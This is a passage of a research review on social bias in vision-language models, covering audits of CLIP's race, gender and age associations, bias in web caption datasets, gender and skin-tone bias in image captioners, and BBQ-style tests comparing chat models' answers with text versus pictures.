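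Adding the label "child" lowered the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%, but barely changed the share for people in their thirties, which went from 13.9% to 13.4%. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the list of labels as well as on CLIP, and a different list could change the ranking of the groups.

In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP label photographs of members of the United States Congress and counted every label whose probability passed a threshold. With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men, so the stereotyped labels mostly had lower probabilities than the correct ones. With a list of tags collected from three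 commercial image taggers, CLIP attached "blonde" and "brown hair" more often to women and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in Google's tagger, so it is not unique to CLIP.

### White as the default

Several audits suggest that CLIP treats White as the default race. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) gave CLIP a choice between labels that named a race and the plain label "a photo of a person". CLIP chose the plain label for 47.9% of White people, but for at most 5.0% of people in each of several other groups, including Black, East Asian and Latino people. CLIP's training captions would produce this pattern if their writers mentioned race mainly when describing people who are not White.

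Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP for hypodescent, or the one-drop rule, which is the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with the lower status. They morphed photographs of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into photographs of people who identified as White, in series of 21 images that changed the mixture by 5% at each step. They made 1,000 series for each pairing and checked which of the two race labels CLIP associated more strongly with the halfway image.

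| Halfway image | CLIP preferred the minority label |
|---|---|
| Asian and White women | 89.1% |
| Latina and White women | 75.8% |
| Black and White women | 69.7% |
| Black and White men | 53.8% |

CLIP showed no hypodescent for Asian and White men or for Latino and White men. Psychologists have also found hypodescent in people, but the effect was stronger for male faces, so CLIP did not simply reproduce the human pattern.

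CLIP could also produce these results without having learned anything about mixed ancestry, as long as the word "White" carries little information about a face. As a Black man's face turned into a White man's, its similarity to the Black label fell while its similarity to the White label hardly changed. The preferred label therefore switches where similarity to Black drops below similarity to White, and that point need not be in the middle of the series. Wolfe and colleagues themselves argue that White is the default in CLIP, because across each series, similarity to "person" correlated with similarity to "White" at 0.60 to 0.82, and with the other race labels at only 0.11 to 0.40.

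In the series of Black and White men, the images closest to the Black label also tended to be closer to unpleasant words such as "grief" and "agony" than to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", with a correlation of 0.48.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested whether CLIP, BLIP and SLIP associate being American with being White. They used photographs of 597 US volunteers who had stated their own race or ethnicity. An embedding association test compared the faces with words like "we" and "ours" and words like "they" and "theirs". In CLIP, the "we" words were closer to White faces than to Asian faces (an effect size of 0.46) or Latino faces (0.45), but there was no difference between White and Black faces (−0.01). In BLIP, a related model that can also write text, the "we" words were closer to White faces in all three comparisons.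 In SLIP, a variant of CLIP with extra training on images alone, they were closer to White faces than to Black or Asian faces, but closer to Latino faces than to White ones (−0.49).

The bias is easier to see in BLIP's answers. To the question "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. When asked which state a person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers.

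Wolfe and Caliskan also compared CLIP with census data. For each state, they ranked 432 faces, 108 from each of four racial groups, by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state, and kept the top 108. The racial make-up of these faces followed the census fairly closely, with census figures accounting for 74% of the variation between states (R² = 0.74). CLIP generally returned more Black and Asian faces and fewer White ones than the census would predict. This does not by itself indicate a bias, because a random ranking would return about 25% of each group, which is already far above the Black or Asian share of most states' populations.

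### Gender and sexual objectification

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, collected 70 pictures of men and 70 of women from Google searches in each of nine world regions, and used CLIP to match each picture to one of 308 personality adjectives. For the pictures found with Arabic searches in West Asia and North Africa, the most common match for men was "knowledgeable" (22 pictures), and the most common for women were "modest" (19) and "feminine" (18). The next most common for men, "cowardly" and "meek", fit no obvious stereotype of men. None of these traits is visible in a photograph, so CLIP can only have relied on associations, perhaps with clothing. Some of the stereotyping may already have been in the pictures, because search engines also affect which men and women appear in the results.

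Mandal and colleagues also describe an audit by Robert Wolfe and others of sexual objectification. It found that CLIP associated images of women more with words about sex, and images of men more with business and science. Image generators that relied on CLIP also sexualised girls.

### Have newer encoders improved?

All of these audits except Mandal's date from 2021 and 2022, and most examined the models OpenAI released in 2021. Developers have since trained many successors on other data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models, from 102 million to 5 billion parameters, with 26 embedding association tests. Each test measured which of two groups a model places closer to pleasant words or pictures. The tests compared White and Black people, women and men, and young and old people.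 As a check, they also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

In 79% of the 3,406 results, the association ran in the same direction as in studies of people. That figure includes tests of flowers and instruments, which had by far the largest effects, averaging above 1. The effects in tests about people were weaker and depended on the modality. When the test compared pictures of faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average effect for race was negative, meaning that Black faces were closer to the pleasant words. This seems to conflict with the hypodescent study, which found a correlation between the Black label and unpleasantness. The age bias favoured young people in text but old people in pictures. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) also found that gender stereotypes differed between CLIP's image and text encoders.

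The newer encoders still contain social associations, but these differ from one encoder to another. It is also unclear how much they affect what people do with the models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces them into image and text retrieval, where a model uses its embeddings directly. The evidence is less consistent when developers train an encoder further for a particular task. *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews one study that found no effect of the original bias on the final task, and another that found an effect only when the data for the further training were scarce or biased.

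### Encoders that learn from images alone

Image encoders can learn stereotypes without captions. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the embedding association test to images and applied it to two encoders trained on the 1.2 million images in ImageNet without labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learns to give similar embeddings to two distorted versions of the same image. The table shows some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 10% level.

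| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with the liberal arts | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86* | 1.38* |
| Light skin with pleasant pictures, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| European Americans with pleasant pictures, African Americans with unpleasant ones | −0.62 | −0.57 |
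| Young people with pleasant pictures, old people with unpleasant ones | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The 10% threshold is lenient, but at least 13 of the 30 results (15 tests on each of two encoders) passed it, when chance would produce about three. Neither encoder had processed any text, but they could have learned to connect men with offices from photographs on the web, which often show men in offices. *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases in Self-Supervised Learning Visual Models* (Sirotkin et al., 2022) points out that training without human labels removes the labellers' biases but not those in the pictures.

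### Is CLIP worse than either?

In their 2021 audit *Multimodal datasets*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues asked whether learning from images and text together makes a model more likely to sexualise women in text than its language-only counterpart, or in images than its image-only counterpart. None of the audits above answers this question. Ghate and colleagues do report "unimodal" tests, which use only pictures or only text, but they ran them on CLIP's own encoders, each of which had learned from the other modality during training.

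The closest comparison is between two separate studies. Ghate and colleagues tested CLIP models on the groups from Steed and Caliskan's picture tests of image-only encoders, but with new pleasant and unpleasant pictures. They report that the original pleasant and unpleasant pictures gave results in the same direction. On the race test, the image-only encoders scored about −0.6 and the CLIP models scored above zero on average, which is closer to the human stereotype. On the age test, the image-only encoders scored about 0.5 and the CLIP models scored below zero, which is further from the human stereotype. These differences don't reliably show a trend, because the image-only results rest on six pictures per group and were not significant, and the CLIP models were trained on at least ten times as many images.

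A fair test would be to train one encoder on the images in a collection, one on the captions and one on the image-caption pairs, then run the same association tests on all three. For text, researchers could start with GPT-2, a text-only language model whose design CLIP's text encoder follows on a smaller scale. Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's captions contain about as many words as GPT-2's training text, although captions and web pages are different kinds of writing.

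Until somebody runs such a test, the audits are evidence that CLIP contains stereotypes, but not that its stereotypes are stronger than those of single-modality encoders. They are also evidence that an equally strong association can cause harm in more ways in CLIP, because CLIP can attach any word to any face without further training. An image-only encoder may place Black faces close to pictures of weapons, but it cannot label a person a thief until somebody trains it to use that label.

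### What the captions contain

To train CLIP, OpenAI collected images whose captions contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs per term. This balanced the topics but not the people. OpenAI has never released the data, so auditors have studied LAION-400M, a public collection that volunteers built to imitate it. *Multimodal datasets* reported pornographic, misogynistic and racist material in that collection. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP with 374 words covering ten types of bias. They found that the stereotypes CLIP showed in the examples they examined also appeared in a large image-text dataset used to train CLIP models.

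Girrbach and colleagues used software to detect and label people across all of LAION-400M rather than a sample. The software labelled about 42% of the people it detected as men and 35% as women. The researchers then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with those in the full dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
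|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Captions of images of men were also negative in tone more often than those of women (33% against 21%), and the figure was 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. A caption about a crime may accompany a picture of a victim, a lawyer or an actor, so these counts don't show how often captions describe the person pictured as a criminal. But contrastive training doesn't distinguish these roles well either, because it rewards CLIP for moving its representations of the face and the word closer together.

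Girrbach and colleagues tested how much of this reaches the models, using more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations. For each word, they computed the share of women in the images whose captions contained it, then measured whether CLIP models trained on the same dataset placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. With one set of words, the two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. They report that a linear fit to the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in the models.

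This is the best available evidence that CLIP's gender bias follows its data, but it doesn't show whether CLIP amplifies that bias, because Girrbach and colleagues measured bias in the data and in the model on different scales. The figure describes how well the data predict the ranking and spacing of words from male to female, so a model that exaggerated every association by the same factor would fit the line equally well. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that amplification may account for some of the bias that the line fails to predict, but it could just as well affect the line's slope.

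### More data, larger models, cleaner data

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), another audit by Birhane and colleagues, tested some developers' hope that the faults of web data would average out at a sufficient scale. It compared LAION-400M with a successor of two billion pairs and found a higher rate of hateful captions in the larger dataset. It also compared CLIP models of the same design trained on each dataset, using photographs of faces and a version of OpenAI's labelling experiment. According to Girrbach and colleagues, this line of work found that models trained on the larger dataset were more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. This is a reason to doubt that the faults average out, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger dataset also contained a higher proportion of hateful text.

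Other studies disagree about how size affects bias. Hugo Berg and colleagues compared nine CLIP models in 2022 and found that larger datasets were associated with less bias. Ghate and colleagues found that bias in their 131 models depended on which dataset the developers had used, with no significant effect of the number of images, the number of parameters or the design of the model. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that scale did matter in 43 CLIP models, but they studied the snap judgements that people make about character from faces, and a larger dataset may teach a model more of these. The studies need not contradict one another, because they covered different biases and different models, with hardly any controlled pairs.

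Findings on whether cleaner data reduces bias also seem to conflict. Ghate and colleagues report that filtering datasets for quality was associated with more bias. Their baseline was models trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". Compared with these, models trained on data that a neural network had selected scored 0.61 higher on the association tests, and models trained on LAION scored 0.33 higher.

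These figures deserve some caution because the regression pooled all 26 tests, eight of which, judging by their descriptions, concerned flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A better model should learn that flowers are pleasant, and the scores on these tests did rise with the models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. For people, the only significant positive correlation was for race in the picture-only test, at 0.35. For gender, two of the correlations were negative, because more accurate models associated men with pleasantness more strongly. Some of the "bias" that filtering adds may therefore be harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness. A separate analysis of the tests about people would have shown how much of it is.

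Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reached a more favourable conclusion about curated data. They tested 194 models for reliance on misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies an object, and measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Curated datasets improved results by up to 25% over uncurated ones of similar scale. Larger models helped less as the test became harder. The rank correlation between scale and performance was 0.68 for ordinary image recognition, 0.48 with one misleading cue and 0.05 with several. This result is compatible with the one from Ghate and colleagues, because a model can recognise people in a disadvantaged group more accurately and still place them closer to unpleasant words. Both studies found that the choice of data matters more consistently than model size.

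Balancing the data is another option, but equal numbers of men and women would not be enough. Suppose 12 of a dataset's 60 images of men are captioned "engineer", and 2 of its 40 images of women are. If a developer weights the images of women to count as 60, the 2 engineers count as 3. Women's share of the engineers rises from 14% to 20%, but an image of a man is still four times as likely to be captioned "engineer". To remove the association, the developer would have to balance the groups within each caption word, which is difficult for thousands of words and harder still for race, because some groups hardly appear in the data. Girrbach and colleagues recommend controlled experiments with rebalanced data as the next step.

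## Do image captioning systems exaggerate gender and race?

Human annotators wrote five captions for each COCO image, and many captioners are trained on these captions. Researchers can therefore check whether a captioner's sentences are more stereotyped than the human ones, whereas CLIP has no such natural point of comparison. Comparing the captions can show that captioners exaggerate stereotypes, but not that combining images with text is the cause.

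### How the setting can decide the gender

At each step, a captioner computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far:

p(next word | words so far, image)

In the simplest method, a captioning system repeatedly adds the most likely next word to the caption until it produces an end marker. During training, the system learns to give a high probability to whatever word the annotator wrote next.

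This procedure doesn't require the captioner to base the gender word on the person in the picture. Suppose annotators described pictures of snowboarders seen from behind, in helmets and thick jackets, and wrote "man" for 60% of them, "person" for 25% and "woman" for 15%. A well-trained captioner will give the three words roughly those probabilities after "A". Because it picks the most likely word, it will write "man" for all such pictures, although annotators did so for only 60%. The captioner also uses the words it has already written to choose later ones, so "man" can affect whether it mentions a tie or a dress later in the sentence.

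Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, found this kind of exaggeration in a standard captioner. They fine-tuned it on a subset of COCO with about three men for every woman. On test images, it described 34.1% of the women as men, but only 4.2% of the men as women. It also exaggerated links between gender and objects. Human annotators used a male word for 40% of the people pictured with motorcycles, and the captioner did so for 81%. Annotators used a female word for 40% of the people pictured with umbrellas, and the captioner did so for 64%.

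The researchers tested which part of a picture the gender word depended on by blanking out one small square at a time and recording which square lowered the word's probability most. That square lay on the person in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for a random square. When they covered the people entirely, the captioner still wrote male words more than three times as often as female ones.

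### Equalizer: fewer wrong genders

Burns and colleagues' remedy, Equalizer, adds two penalties to the captioner's training:

- with the person covered up: | p(woman) − p(man) |
- with a woman in view: p(man) / p(woman), and the reverse for a man

The first penalty discourages the captioner from favouring either gender when the evidence is missing. The second discourages it from giving both genders similar probabilities when the evidence is there, but does not discourage it from writing "person". If the captioner gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for a picture of a woman, the second penalty is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if "woman" fell to 0.25, "man" fell to 0.1 and "person" rose to 0.65.

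| | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral word | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard captioner | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Equalizer reduced the overall error rate from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. About half of the improvement for women came from naming their gender correctly and half from using neutral words, which don't count as errors. For men, Equalizer mostly replaced correct gender words with neutral ones. Training the captioner on as many women as men was a simpler remedy but barely helped. The captioner still described 33.8% of the women as men. As with CLIP's data, equal totals don't balance the genders within each setting.

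The gender labels are a weakness because they came from human captions, and Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes wrote "man" when the picture didn't reveal the person's gender. When later annotators checked 5,413 images with caption-based labels, they agreed with the label for only 66.3%. They chose the opposite gender for 1.4% and could not reliably assign a single gender to the remaining 32.3%, for example because the person was too small. Some of the captioning model's recorded errors may therefore be cases where its caption differed from a human's guess about the person's gender.

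### Skin tone in COCO captions

Those later annotators worked on *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), led by a different Zhao from the one who led *Men Also Like Shopping*. They labelled the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people, using a six-point scale from dermatology whose lower half counted as "lighter" and upper half as "darker". Of these people, 61.0% were lighter-skinned, 8.1% were darker-skinned, and the rest were unclear. Only 226 of the 15,762 images were of darker-skinned women.

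Human annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. They treated white as the default, a habit that may also explain some of CLIP's behaviour. Because race words are so rare, researchers have to look for racial bias in the rest of the caption.

Zhao and colleagues trained six captioners, three with older designs and three built on the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Four of the six matched the human captions slightly better for images of lighter-skinned people. The gap was 1.9 to 3.2 points on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording on which these four scored above 90. SPICE, which measures whether a caption identifies the right objects and attributes, showed no clear gap.

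Differences in wording are harder to test because the pictures differ too, with darker-skinned people appearing outdoors more often, for instance. The researchers therefore covered up the people, paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned one, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, or 876 images. A classifier could not tell the two groups apart using only the backgrounds. The researchers then compared how positive the captions were, and tested how well a classifier could guess skin tone from a caption's overall meaning or from its choice of common words, where a classifier score of 50 is chance.

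| Captions by | Gap in positive tone | Guessing from meaning | Guessing from vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Three older captioners | 0.3 to 1.0 | 52.2 to 55.8 | 62.8 to 65.9 |
| Three newer captioners | 0.6 to 1.0 | 54.0 to 56.3 | 64.4 to 68.0 |

On two of the three measures, machine captions differed less between groups than human captions did, partly because machine captions are blander. Only the third measure, vocabulary, suggested exaggeration, and only one captioner, AoANet, clearly showed a larger difference than people did once the margins of error are included. At least some of the words were innocuous. For example, "road" was more typical than "street" of AoANet's captions for darker-skinned people.

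Zhao and colleagues conclude that newer captioners differ more between groups than older ones, but the evidence is thin. On the measure of vocabulary differences, the newer models average about two points higher, yet one older model scored 65.9 and the newer Oscar only 64.4. A more worrying change is that all three newer models used offensive language in their captions. One of them also used racial or cultural labels in 14 captions, and in 10 of these, no human caption for the picture had such a label. It described a crowded farmers' market as a "mexican restaurant".

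### Measuring leakage

Another way to measure amplification is to hide the words that name a person's group and test how well the group can be guessed from the rest of the caption. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) replaced words such as "woman", "his" and "waitress" with a neutral marker. It then trained one classifier to guess the pictured person's gender from the captioner's sentences and another to guess it from human captions. Because people use a wider vocabulary than the captioner, the paper also blanked out any word in the human captions that the captioner never used.

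Each set of N captions gets a leakage score:

L = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · rᵢ

Here sᵢ is the classifier's confidence in its guess about caption i, and rᵢ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Amplification, which they call LIC, is the difference:

LIC = L(model captions) − L(human captions)

Here are four pictures with invented captions and confidences.

| Person | Human caption | Score | Model caption | Score |
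|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A [gender] waits at a bus stop | 0.55 | A [gender] in a dress holding a bag | 0.90 |
| Man | A [gender] in a tie reads a paper | 0.80 | A [gender] wearing a suit and tie | 0.90 |
| Woman | A [gender] cycles past a shop | 0 (wrong guess) | A [gender] riding a bike | 0 (wrong guess) |
| Man | A [gender] eats lunch outdoors | 0.55 | A [gender] eating a large sandwich | 0.70 |

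The human captions average 0.475 and the model's average 0.625, so LIC, the difference, is 0.15, or 15 on the researchers' 100-point scale. A classifier that learned nothing would be right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives a leakage score of 25.

All nine captioners tested had positive LIC scores for gender, from 3.7 to 11.8. Most of the leakage was already in the human captions, which scored about 39, well above the no-leakage level of 25. For Oscar, the human captions exceeded that level by 14.3 points and the captioner added another 9.2. The scores also depend on the classifier. With a fine-tuned BERT, the lowest LIC score fell to −0.8 and the next lowest to 0.3.

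For skin tone, LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6 with the main classifier and from 0.3 to 4.3 with the fine-tuned BERT. The test set had only 220 images, and the scores for the models' captions varied by one to three points between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

### When fewer errors bring more stereotypes

Equalizer had the highest gender LIC score of the nine captioners. Compared with the same captioner without the two penalties, it lowered gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. LIC also rose when measured with the other two classifiers.

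Hirota and colleagues suggest that training Equalizer to get gender right leads it to add words that typically go with that gender. They give examples in which its captions include a suit and tie that the picture doesn't show. This is plausible, because the penalties apply only to the words "man" and "woman", and once a caption contains one of them, the captioner may add other words to match. But leakage can also rise for a harmless reason, since more accurate descriptions of people's clothes will reveal their gender more often. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to count how many of the revealing words were false.

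The leakage measure also doesn't separate the two directions of amplification, from object to gender and from gender to object. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) introduces a version that scores each direction separately, from −100 to 100. Eight of 13 captioners exaggerated the link from object to gender. When the researchers gradually covered the people in the pictures, BLIP's score in this direction rose from 10 to 33, as it should if the captioner relies more on the surroundings when it sees less of the person.

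In the other direction, from gender to object, all 13 scored below zero, which Nair and colleagues interpret as a reduction in bias. This is doubtful. Their score compares a quantity for model captions, m, with the same quantity for human captions, h:

score = 100 · (m − h) / (m + h)

Each quantity is a gender classifier's accuracy multiplied by how common the object is in the captions and divided by how common the gender is. A classifier that guesses is right about half the time, so a fall in accuracy could at most halve the quantity, which would give a score of −33. Eleven of the 13 captioners scored below −33, and the chat model LLaVA scored −76. Much of the drop must therefore come from how often the captions mention objects, which does not measure stereotyping.

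Their results for Equalizer are consistent with the leakage scores. Compared with a plain captioner, its object-to-gender score fell slightly, from 27 to 26, and its gender-to-object score rose from −44 to −9. However, the plain captioner wasn't trained on Equalizer's additional data, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

### Longer captions written by machines

Developers increasingly train captioning models on captions written by other models, because these are more detailed than human ones. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2024) compared COCO's human captions with three machine-enriched sets for the same images. GPT-4 Vision wrote one set, ShareGPT4V, and ChatGPT produced the other two by merging human captions with the output of vision models. The researchers then fine-tuned BLIP on each set and measured leakage again, always relative to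 human captions.

| Training captions | Average length (tokens) | Leakage in the captions | Leakage after training BLIP on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

They conclude that more descriptive captions are more biased. But a classifier given 166 tokens has far more information than one given 11, even if every detail is true and relevant. A fairer test would cut all the captions to the same length.

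Their other measures are less open to this objection. The machine-written captions got the person's gender wrong in 1.4% to 3.2% of cases, depending on the set. They also mentioned objects that were in the picture at different rates for men and women. The average gap was 7.0 points in human captions, 24.9 in ShareGPT4V and 30.5 in the captions of the BLIP model trained on it. These gaps don't always follow a stereotype, since the ShareGPT4V captions were more likely to mention a visible handbag when the person was a man.

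Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in web images. They generated new captions for the people in LAION-400M, and crime-related words appeared almost three times as often for men as for women. They could not separate the effect of the images from that of the captioning model, but judged the model's effect to be small because crime-related words were rare.

### Chat models as captioners

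Current chat models make far fewer mistakes about gender than the 2018 captioner. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, by having them caption COCO pictures of one person whose gender was clear to annotators. The error rates for men and women differed by less than two points for every model. The gap was 30 points for the 2018 captioner, although its test pictures were less carefully selected.

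The researchers then showed each model up to eight captioned example pictures before the picture it had to describe. In most models, examples showing only men led to more errors about women, and examples showing only women led to more errors about men. The effect on captions was small. Phi-3.5-vision made errors about 2.3% of women after eight examples of men and 0.8% after eight examples of women.

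The effect on pronouns was much larger. The researchers gave the models a picture of, for example, a doctor and a patient with the words "The doctor and", then checked whether "his" or "her" was the more likely next word. Qwen-VL got the pronoun wrong for 85.5% of the women after examples of men, but for only 9.7% after examples of women. The test has no neutral option, and the models may just have repeated the pronoun in the example texts. The researchers didn't test the example texts without their pictures, which would have shown whether the pictures played any part. In question answering, where the answer seldom depends on gender, the choice of examples made almost no difference.

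Choosing examples by their similarity to the new picture, a common way to improve captions, didn't remove the problem. The collection contained about twice as many men as women, so the selected examples were mostly of men. With this method, Phi-3.5-vision was at least as biased toward men as with examples of men only.

A model that makes few errors on clear pictures may still guess a person's gender when the picture is unclear. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two older chat models on COCO images in which annotators could not tell the person's gender, for instance because the person was facing away. LLaVA-1.5 used gendered words in 36.2% of its captions and the later LLaVA-NeXT in 15.9%. These figures combine male and female words, so they don't show whether the models guessed one gender more often than the other.

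### Is it the picture or the language?

None of these experiments compares a captioner with a matching single-modality model. Hirota and colleagues came closest in their 2022 study, when they tested two captioners on pictures from which they had removed the object most strongly associated with a gender, the person, or both. The table shows the leakage scores. An unbiased captioner would score 25.

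| Picture | SAT | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Without the object | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| Without the person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Without both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

They took the remaining 12 to 14 points as evidence that the language model itself is a major source of bias, but that doesn't follow. Leakage measures how well a classifier can guess who was in a particular picture, and a language model that receives no information about the picture cannot help it guess. Such a model might mention skateboards often, but it would do so equally often for men and women. Some clues must have remained in the background or in the outline of the covered person, unless the classifier was overconfident. A classifier that guessed at random with 75% confidence would score 37.5.

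The language model can still turn a faint clue into a strong stereotype, and the test can't measure how much it does this. To find out, researchers could remove the gender word from a human-written caption, such as "A ___ holding an umbrella in the rain", and have two models fill in the blank. A text-only model would be given just the caption, while a captioner built on the same language model would also be given the picture with the person covered. If the captioner's answers were more stereotyped, the image would be adding to the bias. If both models' answers were equally stereotyped, the captioner's bias could come from language alone.

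## Are chat models more biased when they see a person than when they read about one?

Chat models with vision allow a closer comparison of text and images than captioners do, because the same model can read about two people or process a picture of them. Most such tests show more bias with pictures, but at least one shows less. The result seems to depend largely on whether the model can decline to answer.

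### The written questions

Most of these studies start from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of more than 58,000 written items that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Each item describes a situation with two people from different social groups. In one, a board meeting is delayed because a man and a woman are late, and the model has to say who the secretary was, choosing the man, the woman or "unknown".

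*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which introduces a Filipino version of BBQ, describes the format. The short form of each situation leaves out the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is always right. A longer form adds that information in a sentence or two, so the right answer is one of the two people.

Each situation also has an opposite question, such as who the board chair was rather than who the secretary was. A model that picks the woman as secretary and the man as chair is following a stereotype, while one that picks the man both times may favour men or whichever option comes first.

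### Turning sentences into pictures

For Melange, Rezaei and colleagues used seven of BBQ's categories: age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability. They split each situation into a place and two characters, and had the image generator Flux draw each part separately. Flux made 50 candidate pictures of each character. A chat model with vision then discarded any that showed more than one person, looked like a cartoon, hid much of the face or contained nudity.

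The same kind of model labelled each character's apparent age, gender and race, so the researchers could pair characters who differed in the attribute under test but matched on the other labels. In a question about wealth, for instance, both people would have the same apparent age group, gender and race. After human annotators checked the pictures, the researchers combined characters and backgrounds in ten ways for each of 12,640 scenarios, which gave 126,400 images.

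They then tested 23 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in three settings:

- **Text only:** the original situation and question, with answer options that name the two people's groups.
- **Picture only:** the picture and the question, with options for the person on the left, the person on the right and "unknown".
- **Picture with context:** the same, plus a neutral description of the scene that mentions neither person.

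All the scenarios are of the short kind, so the right answer is always "unknown". The fairness ratio is the share of answers that are "unknown", so it measures how often a model abstains.

Every model abstained less often with pictures than with text. The abstention rate fell by 29.1 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 10 to 53 points.

| Model | "Unknown" with text | "Unknown" with pictures | Change in points |
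|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.4% | 12.9% | −34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.9% | 65.7% | −25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 93.5% | 80.6% | −12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0% | 85.2% | −9.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.2% | 56.8% | −28.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.9% | 38.4% | −52.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 91.7% | 78.5% | −13.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8% | 80.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.6% | 54.2% | −41.4 |

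In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the gap shrank steadily as the models grew. That pattern didn't hold elsewhere, and InternVL3.5-38B, one of the bigger models, had the largest gap. Rezaei and colleagues also suggest that the gap may depend on whether a model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its network for each word, because the Qwen3.6 model of this type (35B-A3B) had three times the gap of the ordinary one. But in the InternVL3.5 family, the mixture-of-experts model (30B-A3B) had the smallest gap, so this explanation is not convincing either.

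The percentage-point drop in abstentions can understate how much a weaker model changed. Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 37% of the written questions and 3% of the pictured ones. This 34-point drop is only slightly above average, but it means the model abstained about 90% less often.

One worry about the measure is that a model might answer "unknown" because it cannot make out the people in the picture. To check this, seven of the models were asked which person had the relevant attribute, such as who looked wealthier. They were right 90.5% to 93.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did slightly better when asked whether the attribute was present. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 92.6% right but abstained on only 8% of the bias questions. Leaving out the pictures that each model had misread changed its abstention rate by about one percentage point at most.

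So the models could usually tell the two people apart, and those that abstained most were no worse at it. Small gaps between models may not mean much, though, because InternVL3.5-38B abstained on 38.4% of pictured questions in the main results but 46.9% in the recognition test results.

### How many more stereotyped answers is that?

A model that answers "unknown" less often is not necessarily stereotyping more, because it can pick either person. Rezaei and colleagues therefore calculated how often the answers that picked someone agreed with the stereotype.

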